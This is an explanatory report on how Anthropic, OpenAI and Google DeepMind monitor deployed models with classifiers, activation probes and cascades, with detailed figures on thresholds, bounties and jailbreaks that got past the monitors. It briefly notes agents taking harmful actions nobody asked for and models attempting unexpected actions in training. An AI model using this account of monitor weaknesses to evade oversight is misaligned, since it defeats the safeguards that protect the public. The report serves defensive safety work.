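# Classifier and probe monitors in production at frontier AI developers

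## What these monitors are and how their performance is measured

A monitor is an automated system that checks how people use a deployed AI model, or what the model itself does, and flags cases that look dangerous. It is separate from the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all run monitors on models they offer to the public. Most of these monitors look for requests for help with biological or chemical weapons or with cyberattacks. Others check AI agents for harmful actions, including ones no user asked for. Agents are models that carry out tasks by running commands and using software tools.

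### Why developers add monitors to refusal training

A large language model learns a lot of science and programming from its training text, and some of this knowledge would be useful to an attacker. Developers therefore train the model further to refuse dangerous requests. They show it examples of good refusals, then reward the answers preferred by human raters or by another AI system applying written principles. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its report on safeguards that this training changes the model's surface behaviour but not its underlying capabilities. People keep finding new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that they work on monitors at Google DeepMind because current training methods do not make refusals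 robust enough.

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model would also keep out useful knowledge, because the same facts about pathogens serve vaccine research and the same facts about software flaws help people repair them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, removing all such material would badly damage a model's usefulness, and a model can sometimes work out what is missing from what remains. A monitor instead controls the model's output without changing what the model knows. It also gives an attacker a second obstacle of a different kind, which the developer can retrain or replace without changing the model. A monitor is still a learned system that makes mistakes, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, starts from the premise that no defence is perfectly robust.

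The developers' own safety frameworks also call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches capability levels, set by each company, at which it could contribute to severe harm. One such threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models that reach this threshold, Anthropic plans to maintain classifiers at least as robust as its first-generation ones.

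OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar "High" threshold for biology and chemistry and another for cybersecurity, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model that crosses either. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it must also have safeguards in place during development. OpenAI can argue that misuse is under control in three ways: monitoring, robust refusals, and limiting access to trusted users. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons and for cyberattacks, and lists monitoring among the measures Google may use. Both companies have committed to reaching an acceptable level of risk, but not to using a particular monitor, or any monitor at all, to reach it.

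These rules have already had practical effects. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company then extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation, the company's first. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version of the framework was under way.

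### External classifiers, probes and reasoning monitors

An external classifier is a separate model that sorts text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Developers usually make one by training a small language model on labelled examples. They can also give a general-purpose model fixed instructions and the conversation, and use its classification. An input classifier checks only the prompt and can stop a request before the model starts to answer, while an output classifier checks only the answer. An exchange classifier checks the answer together with the prompt that produced it, which helps when the answer would look harmless on its own. A streaming classifier scores the answer while the model is still generating it and can stop it partway. All of these classifiers process the text a second time, which is expensive. Kramár and colleagues point out that using a classifier as capable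 as the model it guards to check every interaction could double the cost.

Probes need far less computation than separate classifiers. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) it processes. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input; the simplest version multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. The guarded model computes its activations anyway, so the probe is the only extra work. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open Google model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, would need about 8 billion. Probes can check the prompt or monitor an answer token by token. OpenAI calls its version an "activation classifier".

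Probes take little compute, but each one works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so a new model needs a new probe. Probes can also fail on inputs unlike their training examples, and Kramár and colleagues single out very long prompts as a serious case.

A reasoning monitor is a language model, separate from the model it monitors, that works through a written policy before it judges a conversation or an agent's actions. It writes out its reasoning to reach a verdict, whereas an ordinary classifier only returns a score. This makes it slower and more expensive to run, but better suited to cases where a sequence of steps reveals much more than any single message. With an agent, it can examine both the commands the agent issues and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. It can do this before a command runs, so that the system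 can hold the command back, or afterwards from a log. OpenAI lists both arrangements among its possible safeguards. Reviewing a log afterwards is too late to prevent the first harmful action, but it may be in time to prevent the next one.

### What can happen after a flag

A flag is only a signal, and the developer decides what the system does with it. The possible responses, which a developer can combine, are these:

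- Refusal: the system blocks the request and the user gets no answer.
- Cutting the stream: a streaming classifier fires partway through an answer, and the user receives nothing beyond that point.
- Pausing for a second check: generation stops while a more accurate monitor examines the exchange, and then resumes or ends.
- Fallback: the system hands the request to a less capable model, which answers in place of the stronger one.
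- Escalation: the case goes to a more thorough monitor or to a human reviewer.
- Action against the account: the developer restricts or bans the user. OpenAI also mentions channels to law enforcement.

Escalation can involve several steps. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes the system that OpenAI uses internally on its own models. Probes come first, and reviewer models then examine the agent's reasoning and tool use. Investigative agents can read the full transcript, and human responders receive the cases that may need intervention.

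The harm from a false alarm depends on the response it triggers. A mistaken pause may take a moment of a user's time, while a mistaken ban can cut off a laboratory in the middle of a project, so it makes sense to require more evidence for a ban. Developers can also prevent false alarms for some users by exempting them from monitoring. Anthropic, for example, provides for exemptions from its classifiers for trusted users.

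### Error rates, flag rates and overhead

Most classifiers and probes produce a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. Five measures describe the results, and they are easy to confuse because their denominators differ.

| Measure | What it counts | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | harmless cases that the monitor flags | all harmless cases |
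| False negative rate | harmful cases that the monitor misses | all harmful cases |
| Recall | harmful cases that the monitor flags | all harmful cases |
| Precision | harmful cases that the monitor flags | all flagged cases |
| Flag rate | all cases that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly | all traffic |

Recall is one minus the false negative rate. The flag rate is the easiest of the five to measure because it requires only a count. Many developers get it from a shadow deployment, in which a monitor runs on real traffic and records its decisions without acting on them. The other four require someone to determine which cases were harmful.

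A monitor's flag rate is the share of all exchanges it flags, while its false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges it flags. Suppose a monitor flags 100 out of 100,000 exchanges, a flag rate of 0.1%. If 80 of those 100 were real attempts at misuse, the monitor wrongly flagged 20 harmless exchanges and its false positive rate is about 0.02%. If all 100 were harmless, its false positive rate is about 0.1%. When harmful requests are very rare, the flag rate gives a rough ceiling for the false positive rate, because a monitor cannot wrongly flag more exchanges than it flags. The flag rate does not measure recall, because a low rate can mean that the monitor rarely flags harmless exchanges or that it misses nearly all the harmful ones.

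A false positive rate also depends on whose harmless requests go into the test. Kramár and colleagues separate ordinary traffic from what they call hard negatives, which are harmless questions about computer security that resemble attacks. When they choose a threshold, they give an error on ordinary traffic 25 times the weight of an error on a hard negative and ten times the weight of a missed attack. They reason that a monitor should almost never disturb ordinary users, but that an occasional false alarm on a borderline question is tolerable. That is probably right for most customers, but a security professional, whose questions are nearly all borderline, will face a false positive rate far above the average.

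Recall has a similar weakness. Developers measure it on harmful examples that they write themselves, generate with a model or gather from people they pay to attack the system. A monitor with high recall on these examples may still miss new kinds of attack.

Any monitor can raise its recall by flagging more, so a fair comparison requires monitors to flag at the same rate. Cunningham and colleagues adjust each monitor they compare to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then test how many attacks get through.

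Compute overhead is the extra computation that a monitor needs. Developers report it relative to either the model or an older monitor, so the figure means little without its baseline. For example, if an old monitor adds 25% to the computation needed to run a model, and a new monitor needs a fifth as much as the old one, the new monitor's overhead is 20% relative to the old monitor or 5% relative to the model.

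### Why rare harm leads to cascades

Very few people who use a chatbot are trying to build a weapon, so most of the exchanges flagged by even a very accurate monitor can be harmless. In a hypothetical example, 10 out of 10 million exchanges are harmful. The monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, which means it wrongly flags one harmless exchange in 2,000. It would therefore flag 9 harmful exchanges and about 5,000 harmless ones.

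Among 10 million exchanges, the monitor catches 9 of the 10 harmful ones and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones, or about 5,000. Of its roughly 5,009 flags, 9 are right, a precision of about 0.2%. A human reviewer would have to read more than 550 flagged exchanges, on average, to find one real case, and automatic refusal would block about 5,000 harmless requests. Precision depends heavily on how common harm is. If 1,000 exchanges were harmful instead of 10, about 15% of the flags would be right at the same error rates.

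Raising the threshold would cut the false alarms, but it would also let more of the 10 harmful exchanges through. Checking only the flagged exchanges again with a more careful monitor is often a better tradeoff. Suppose this second monitor reviews the 5,009 flagged exchanges, clears 99% of the harmless ones and keeps 8 of the 9 harmful ones. It misses one more harmful exchange, but only about 50 false alarms remain, and precision rises from 0.2% to about 14%.

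In a cascade, a monitor that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a monitor that uses more. Developers can use a slow, capable second monitor because it sees so little of the traffic. They can also set the first monitor to flag generously because, as Cunningham and colleagues explain, a flag at that stage leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. The first stage's flag rate is therefore different from the whole system's refusal rate.

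In a cascade, an attack that the first monitor misses never reaches the second, so the cascade's recall cannot exceed the first monitor's. The harmless exchanges that reach the second monitor are also the ones that look most like attacks, so the 99% in the illustration may be optimistic, especially if both monitors learned from the same examples and make the same mistakes.

### Red-teaming, bounties and universal jailbreaks

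Error rates on a fixed set of examples don't measure how well a monitor handles an attacker who adapts. Developers test this by red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack the safeguards to find weaknesses before someone malicious does. A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. OpenAI lists both as possible evidence that its safeguards work, along with each monitor's precision and recall and the time it takes to fix a known jailbreak.

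Developers most fear a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model past its safeguards on most or all prohibited requests in a domain. Building a weapon would require answers to many questions, and a universal jailbreak could let an attacker get them without finding a new method for each one.

Tests differ in how many questions a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal. Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds consistently on a majority of the target questions in a domain. They tested attacks on eight questions, and counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer. They called an attack that got harmful answers to more than five questions a "high-risk vulnerability", but their headline statements about universal jailbreaks concern attacks that got harmful answers to all eight. Finding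 no universal jailbreak under the stricter rule therefore does not rule out an attack that works on six or seven questions.

The amount of effort matters as much as the rule. Ten skilled people working for a month will find more vulnerabilities than a hundred casual participants will in a weekend, and a larger prize may draw better attackers. To account for some of these differences, Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of high-risk vulnerabilities by the number of queries that red-teamers submitted, and also record how many hours each discovery took, though neither figure corrects for skill.

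## Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from prototype to Claude Opus 4

Early in 2025, Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for building external classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The researchers built two systems this way. A prototype withstood two months of attacks by paid red-teamers but would have refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. An updated version refused far fewer harmless requests, but the researchers tested it mainly on synthetic attacks. In May 2025, Anthropic deployed classifiers of the same kind on Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* introduces the design that has since replaced them, which needs less compute and uses a probe as its first stage.

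All of these systems target universal jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, and so would need reliable answers at nearly every step.

### Turning written rules into training data

The constitution is a list of content categories in plain English, some forbidden and some allowed. In the chemical-weapons version, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed ones include common medicines and school chemistry. The allowed list also contains harmful requests on other subjects, such as phishing scams. These classifiers target one narrow kind of misuse, and Anthropic relies on other safeguards for the rest.

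Sharma and colleagues turn the constitution into training examples in five steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which has no training to refuse, writes requests that span all the categories.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to these requests.
3. Another language model filters out any refusals that slipped in.
4. Software multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, varying the instructions around them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. This step is called augmentation.
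5. The researchers add a pool of harmless requests and answers, which they collected from contractors rather than from users' conversations.

The prototype's training data also included attacks that a language model had invented. The researchers left these out of the updated version because the supposedly harmless examples among them were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels unreliable.

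The method's main advantage is that Anthropic can respond quickly to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new data, without waiting for people to collect and label examples. The allowed categories mattered as much as the forbidden ones. Including them improved robustness by over 40% compared with a classifier that had the same pool of harmless text but no allowed categories. A classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so it misses more attacks. The method's weakness is that synthetic requests may not resemble what real users write. Cunningham and colleagues later suggested that data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers.

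### The input classifier and the streaming output classifier

The system uses two fine-tuned language models, an input classifier and an output classifier. The input classifier receives the user's whole input in a template with a question about whether it is harmful, and its score is the probability it gives to "harmful" coming next. It also learns to block attempts to set up coded communication, which the output classifier might not be able to interpret.

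The streaming output classifier produces a score after every token. Each score estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, given only the part written so far. If the threshold were 0.5 and the first three scores were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the user would receive nothing after the third token, even if the rest would have been harmless.

Training has to reflect the fact that one high score is final. If sₜ is the score at token t, the prediction that the researchers train is

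pₜ = (1 − ω) sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. At first, each token's score counts separately, which keeps learning stable. Later, the prediction pₜ becomes the highest score so far, which determines whether an answer is stopped. At each token, training penalises the gap between pₜ and the correct label for the whole answer. A second term rewards the model for still predicting text well, to keep it from fitting the examples too closely.

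The researchers chose token-by-token scores because these made streaming simpler, although an output classifier that worked like the input classifier performed better in their tests. They also checked whether the updated system stopped answers early enough. It blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attacks, but in 117 cases the user would have received harmful information before the output classifier stopped the answer.

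### The prototype and its two-month bounty

For the prototype, Anthropic fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, and trained them on a constitution covering CBRN weapons. It then ran a bug bounty with HackerOne. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

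Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak and could earn up to $15,000 per report. A language model graded each answer against a list of details that commonly appeared in a helpful-only model's answers. An answer passed if it scored at least half of the helpful-only model's average. For most of the programme, participants could learn which answers had passed and resubmit once. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

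None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at this level. Nine had more than six, but when Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report had more than five. The best participant reached six, even with all of their reports combined. Whether the nine reports count as universal jailbreaks depends on the definition. Sharma and colleagues required success on the "vast majority" of questions, while Cunningham and colleagues later required only a majority, which seven out of ten would meet.

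The grading probably made some of these attacks look more dangerous than they were. When the researchers read the highest-scoring answers, they found that many contained the right technical terms but lacked what someone would need to act on them. One report appeared to answer everything, but this was because an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

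Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, so their headline figure of "over 3,000" hours is close to the bottom of the range. They derived the estimate from usage logs and calibrated it with the hours participants reported, which may be too high.

To see how much each part contributed, the researchers replayed a random tenth of the red-teamers' prompts with different safeguards in place. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against the helpful-only model and 14% against the model with its normal refusal training. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%. The low success rate without classifiers suggests that many participants, trying to get past them, had changed the meaning of their questions so much that even an unguarded model did not give a harmful answer.

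They also made a rough estimate of how partial protection might affect a long project. They assumed that each step succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed advice and 50% with half the detail, and that an attacker facing the classifiers gets full detail for 60% of steps and half for the rest. Each step then succeeds 77% of the time on average, and the chance of finishing a 50-step project falls from about 8% to about two in a million. The estimate depends heavily on treating the steps as independent. Real attackers can notice a failed step and ask again, so the actual reduction would probably be much smaller.

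The prototype's biggest problem was its refusal rate. The researchers had set its thresholds for robustness, and it would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing so much helped it withstand red-teamers but made it impractical to offer to the public.

### The updated version and its costs

The updated version used classifiers built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, to guard a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had a longer list of allowed content, more training data, more augmentation and new thresholds. Its task was also narrower, because its constitution covered only chemical weapons.

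The main test used software-generated attacks that combined known jailbreaks, attacks from internal red-teaming and text transformations, all aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's post on the work (2025), 86% of 10,000 such attacks succeeded against Claude with only its refusal training, and 4.4% succeeded once the classifiers were added. Sharma and colleagues kept 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the augmentation step, to check that the classifiers had not just memorised their training data. No single transformation got answers to all ten questions. These results are encouraging, but they cover only a fixed set of attacks.

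On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. Comparing this with the prototype's 44% overstates the progress, because the prototype covered more kinds of weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the false positive rate was about 1.74%, still far below the prototype's 44%.

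Chemists would have noticed the classifiers much more than the average user:

| Test set | Effect of the updated classifiers |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
| 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat | 3.4% blocked, beyond the 3.6% that Claude itself refused |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark | 1.50% wrongly flagged |
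| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark | 26.05% wrongly flagged |

Sharma and colleagues attribute the high rate on GPQA to the classifiers' limited ability in difficult chemistry. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same robustness but cost more to run.

The updated version added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the unguarded model. The researchers calculated this from the average length of 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges and Anthropic's public price per token for each model, rather than by measuring computation. The average exchange had about 19,300 input tokens and about 600 output tokens, so the input classifier processed about 97% of the tokens that the two classifiers checked. The same classifiers would add a smaller percentage to the cost of running a more expensive model.

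Sharma and colleagues also tried three ways of prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a classifier without further training, including one that let it reason first and one that gave it 32 examples. All three were less robust than the trained classifiers, refused more harmless conversations and cost more.

### The public demo of February 2025

From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers that screened for chemical weapons content. The demo had eight levels, each with one forbidden question, and an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to pass. 13,960 people tried it, but Anthropic's main figures cover the 339 who passed at least one level. They held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours.

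Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them, a team of two people, had found a universal jailbreak. It considered a second participant's method borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and make substantial changes for some other questions. The other two participants got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

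According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four people who succeeded in the demo needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. The average active participant in the prototype's bounty spent about 26 hours. The two systems differed, so this does not show that more time would have broken the prototype, but many of its attackers probably stopped earlier than those four did.

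The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. A real attacker would have no grader and could check an answer only by trying to follow it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could have repaired them. The passing answers tended to contain less detail than a helpful-only model's. On the sixth question, for example, they averaged 6.0 points against 9.6, but on the second they scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. Participants moved on as soon as they passed, so the scores don't show how much detail they could have obtained by continuing.

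### Deployment on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, as its first model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the safeguards that its Responsible Scaling Policy then required for models able to give significant help with CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company applied the standard as a precaution because it had not established that Opus 4 was that capable but could not rule it out after the model's results on CBRN tests.

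The classifiers covered only biological weapons at first, according to a footnote in Anthropic's longer report, although the launch announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, describes safeguards against help with CBRN weapons generally. Anthropic was still considering whether to extend the classifiers to some of the other CBRN categories. The safeguards did not aim to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to withhold single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic continued to monitor the trusted users whom it exempted from some of the blocking.

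The earlier red-teaming is only indirect evidence about the deployed system, because the demo concerned chemical weapons and the production classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false positives. Anthropic acknowledges that these differences might make the production classifiers less robust.

To test the release candidate itself, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions, which produced 10,000 examples. The classifiers blocked the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of them. The new classifiers also blocked 98.3% of attacks that had extracted harmful detail in earlier bounty testing, compared with 93.1% for the previous system. Block rates were lower on two public tests of hazardous knowledge, at 64.6% on WMDP and 72.3% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic had not expected full coverage on these tests because their creators left out the most dangerous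 material. The robustness results are strong, but they cover only attacks Anthropic already knew about.

To test how much a successful jailbreak helps, Anthropic ran a small trial in which 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology planned how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, one had a helpful-only model, and one had a guarded model plus a tool that ran an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists gave the helpful-only group significantly higher scores than the others, and found no significant difference between the jailbreak group and the internet group. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic cautions that other jailbreaks may preserve more of the model's ability.

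### Finding and repairing jailbreaks

Anthropic expected people to break the classifiers and planned to detect this quickly. Before the launch, it ran an invitation-only bounty on the new classifiers, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the guarded model and offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) says participants moved on to Claude Opus 4 on launch day. The safeguards report lists rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for the continuing programme. If a high-quality jailbreak takes 50 hours, the top reward comes to $520 an hour, which Anthropic hoped would make reporting a jailbreak more attractive than selling it.

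Anthropic supplemented the bounty with slower, more accurate classifiers that checked past conversations for attacks the real-time ones had missed, and with outside contractors who watched public forums and black markets. By launch, red-teamers had found what Anthropic calls a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, for which it says it had effective fixes.

The main repair method, which Anthropic calls rapid response, works much like the original training. A language model generates many variations on a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic retrains the classifier on them. In a test with about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, the researchers trained on variations of the first half and tested on the later half. Attack success fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Producing a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes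 and evaluating it took another one to two hours, although putting it into production could take days. Anthropic expected to need weeks or months to respond to attacks that exposed a more basic flaw.

Anthropic's case for this arrangement depends on that speed. It expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available for at most one day in every five to ten. It considered this acceptable because it believed a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so intermittent access would be of limited use. The argument is much weaker if an attacker could get a usable plan in a single day and carry it out without further help. Anthropic was not confident about how likely this was, and said its protection was weaker against threats that need only a little guidance.

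In later red-teaming, Cunningham and colleagues tested a pair of classifiers of this generation, guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, against 695,000 queries. They found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, including four jailbreaks that answered all eight target questions. The red-teamers reported that those four took an average of 27 hours each to find.

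## Anthropic's second-generation classifiers with a probe as first stage

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers evaluated a prompt and its answer separately, so they could miss harmful exchanges in which neither looked harmful alone. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a three-step redesign. They first used an exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt and answer together. This appeared to make the monitoring more robust but required more computation. They then reduced the computation with a cascade, and reduced it much further by using a probe as the cascade's first stage. The final system needs about 3.5% of the computation of the one it replaced, and it flagged one in every 2,000 exchanges in a month-long trial. The evidence that it is also harder to break is much weaker, because red-teamers found few serious vulnerabilities in any version.

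### The exchange classifier

An exchange classifier first checks the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. Then, as the model generates its answer, the classifier judges each batch of tokens together with everything that came before. The system stores the classifier's computations on the prompt and reuses them for every batch, so it processes the prompt only once.

This change required no new training method. Cunningham and colleagues also ran their existing input classifier, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku fine-tuned on synthetic data about CBRN weapons, on answers. A smaller internal model had previously checked the answers, so using a Haiku-sized model increased the computation for monitoring by about 50%. The researchers dropped the separate output classifier, although a developer could keep it as an extra layer of defence.

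Red-teamers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack worked on more than five of the eight questions. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier worked on all eight and took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for such attacks on the older pair. The exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, and the older pair guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers doubt that this difference affected the comparison much, because Sharma and colleagues had found that a system's robustness depends mainly on its classifiers.

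Jailbreaks that get past the classifiers often make the guarded model less capable, and so less useful to the attacker. Under two attacks of the kind that had worked against the older pair of classifiers, Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The difference worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce the model's capability less.

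### A cascade of two exchange classifiers

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller exchange classifier in front of a larger one. They fine-tuned the larger one from Claude Haiku 4.5 and set its threshold so that, on its own, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The smaller one came from an internal model with about a third of the size and cost. Its threshold was low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal red-teaming data, and at that threshold it passed about 10% of all traffic to the larger classifier.

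The cost of such a cascade follows from a simple formula in earlier Anthropic work by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025):

total cost = cost of stage 1 + f × cost of stage 2

Here f is the fraction of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. Harmful traffic is so rare that it barely affects the total. If checking an exchange with the second stage costs 1 unit, the cascade costs

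0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

units per exchange, or less than half as much as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of the 0.43, about 77%. Halving the share of escalated traffic would therefore save only 0.05 units, while a first stage that cost nothing would save 0.33.

Cunningham and colleagues report that the cascade needed 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Much of this saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which alone needed three times less computation than its predecessor. If the cascade then used only 0.43 times as much computation as its second stage alone, the total saving would be a factor of about 7. Either the threefold figure was rounded up generously, or the cascade uses computation that the formula leaves out.

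Participants in the bounty found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, after an average of 33 hours each. None of these attacks got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in this version, with substantial effort and automated tools, so a bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists. In an earlier abstract, Cunningham and colleagues presented the same cascade as their production-grade system and gave only the bounty result.

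### Earlier work on reusing activations

Probes are an obvious candidate for a first stage because they add almost no compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had tested this idea on prompts about biological weapons, using models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family and about 70,000 synthetic training examples.

Anthropic's simplest probe averaged the activations over the whole prompt. It did worse than the smallest separate classifier the researchers tried, probably because a few dangerous lines have little effect on the average of a long prompt. A better version scored every token, kept a running average of the scores and used the highest value of that average. It performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. Retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier worked better still, matching a separate classifier that would add about 25% to the model's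 computation. The researchers estimated that the retrained layer adds about 4% and the probe 0.1%, but these figures are only illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' architecture confidential.

Both methods also worked well as the first stage of a cascade, cutting compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. However, the attacks in the test came from people trying to beat different classifiers on different models, and nobody had yet attacked these two methods directly.

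### How the new probe scores an answer

The probe in the 2026 system calculates a raw score zₜ at each token t and converts it into a probability pₜ that the exchange is harmful:

zₜ = W · xₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

The list xₜ contains the guarded model's activations at that token, W is a list of learned weights, and b is a learned constant. A raw score of 0 means a probability of 50%, 3 means about 95%, and −3 means about 5%.

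Cunningham and colleagues gave the probe activations from every layer of the language model, joined into one long list. With all layers included, about 1.4% of attacks in their test succeeded, and using fewer layers gave worse results. They trained the probe on about a quarter of their exchange data because more examples did not help. They recomputed activations during training because moving stored ones in and out of memory was slower. Recomputing also let them train several versions of the probe at once.

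A single token sometimes gets a very high score for no good reason. During training, the researchers therefore replaced each score with the average of the last 16:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens score −3 and one scores 9, the average is −2.25 and the text still looks harmless. If 16 tokens in a row each score 2, the average is 2, or a probability of about 88%. The probe therefore responds to sustained evidence and mostly ignores isolated spikes. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens let more attacks through.

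In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average:

eₜ = α zₜ + (1 − α) eₜ₋₁

The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old scores lose influence. With the moving average, the system stores only one number between tokens, while the window requires it to store the most recent scores. The moving average therefore uses slightly less memory per answer, which makes the probe easier to run across many simultaneous conversations. The researchers did not try the moving average in training because the window already worked well there.

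### Why streaming needs a different training loss

Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a streaming probe must score each token before the rest of the answer exists. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to give instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training, which weights every token equally, would treat the shared paragraph as harmful in one example and harmless in the other, and push the probe's prediction for this harmless text towards 50%.

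Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

L = Σₜ vₜ ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

vₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The penalty ℓ is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the probe assigns to the correct label. The weights vₜ add up to 1 and come from the softmax function, which gives high scores exponentially more weight than low ones. The researchers set the temperature τ to 1. The weights approach equality as τ rises and concentrate on the highest score as τ approaches 0.

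A made-up answer with only three smoothed scores, −3, −3 and 3, illustrates the effect. The softmax weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995.

| Correct label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

If the answer is harmful, the high score at the end is correct, and the softmax-weighted loss is close to zero. Equal weights would give a large loss because of the low scores at the start. If the answer is harmless, the same high score is a false alarm, and the softmax weights almost triple the loss compared with equal weights. This suits a streaming monitor, because one false alarm stops the answer for good. Weighting each token by the absolute value of its score would not work as well, because strongly negative scores at the start of a harmful answer would then increase the loss.

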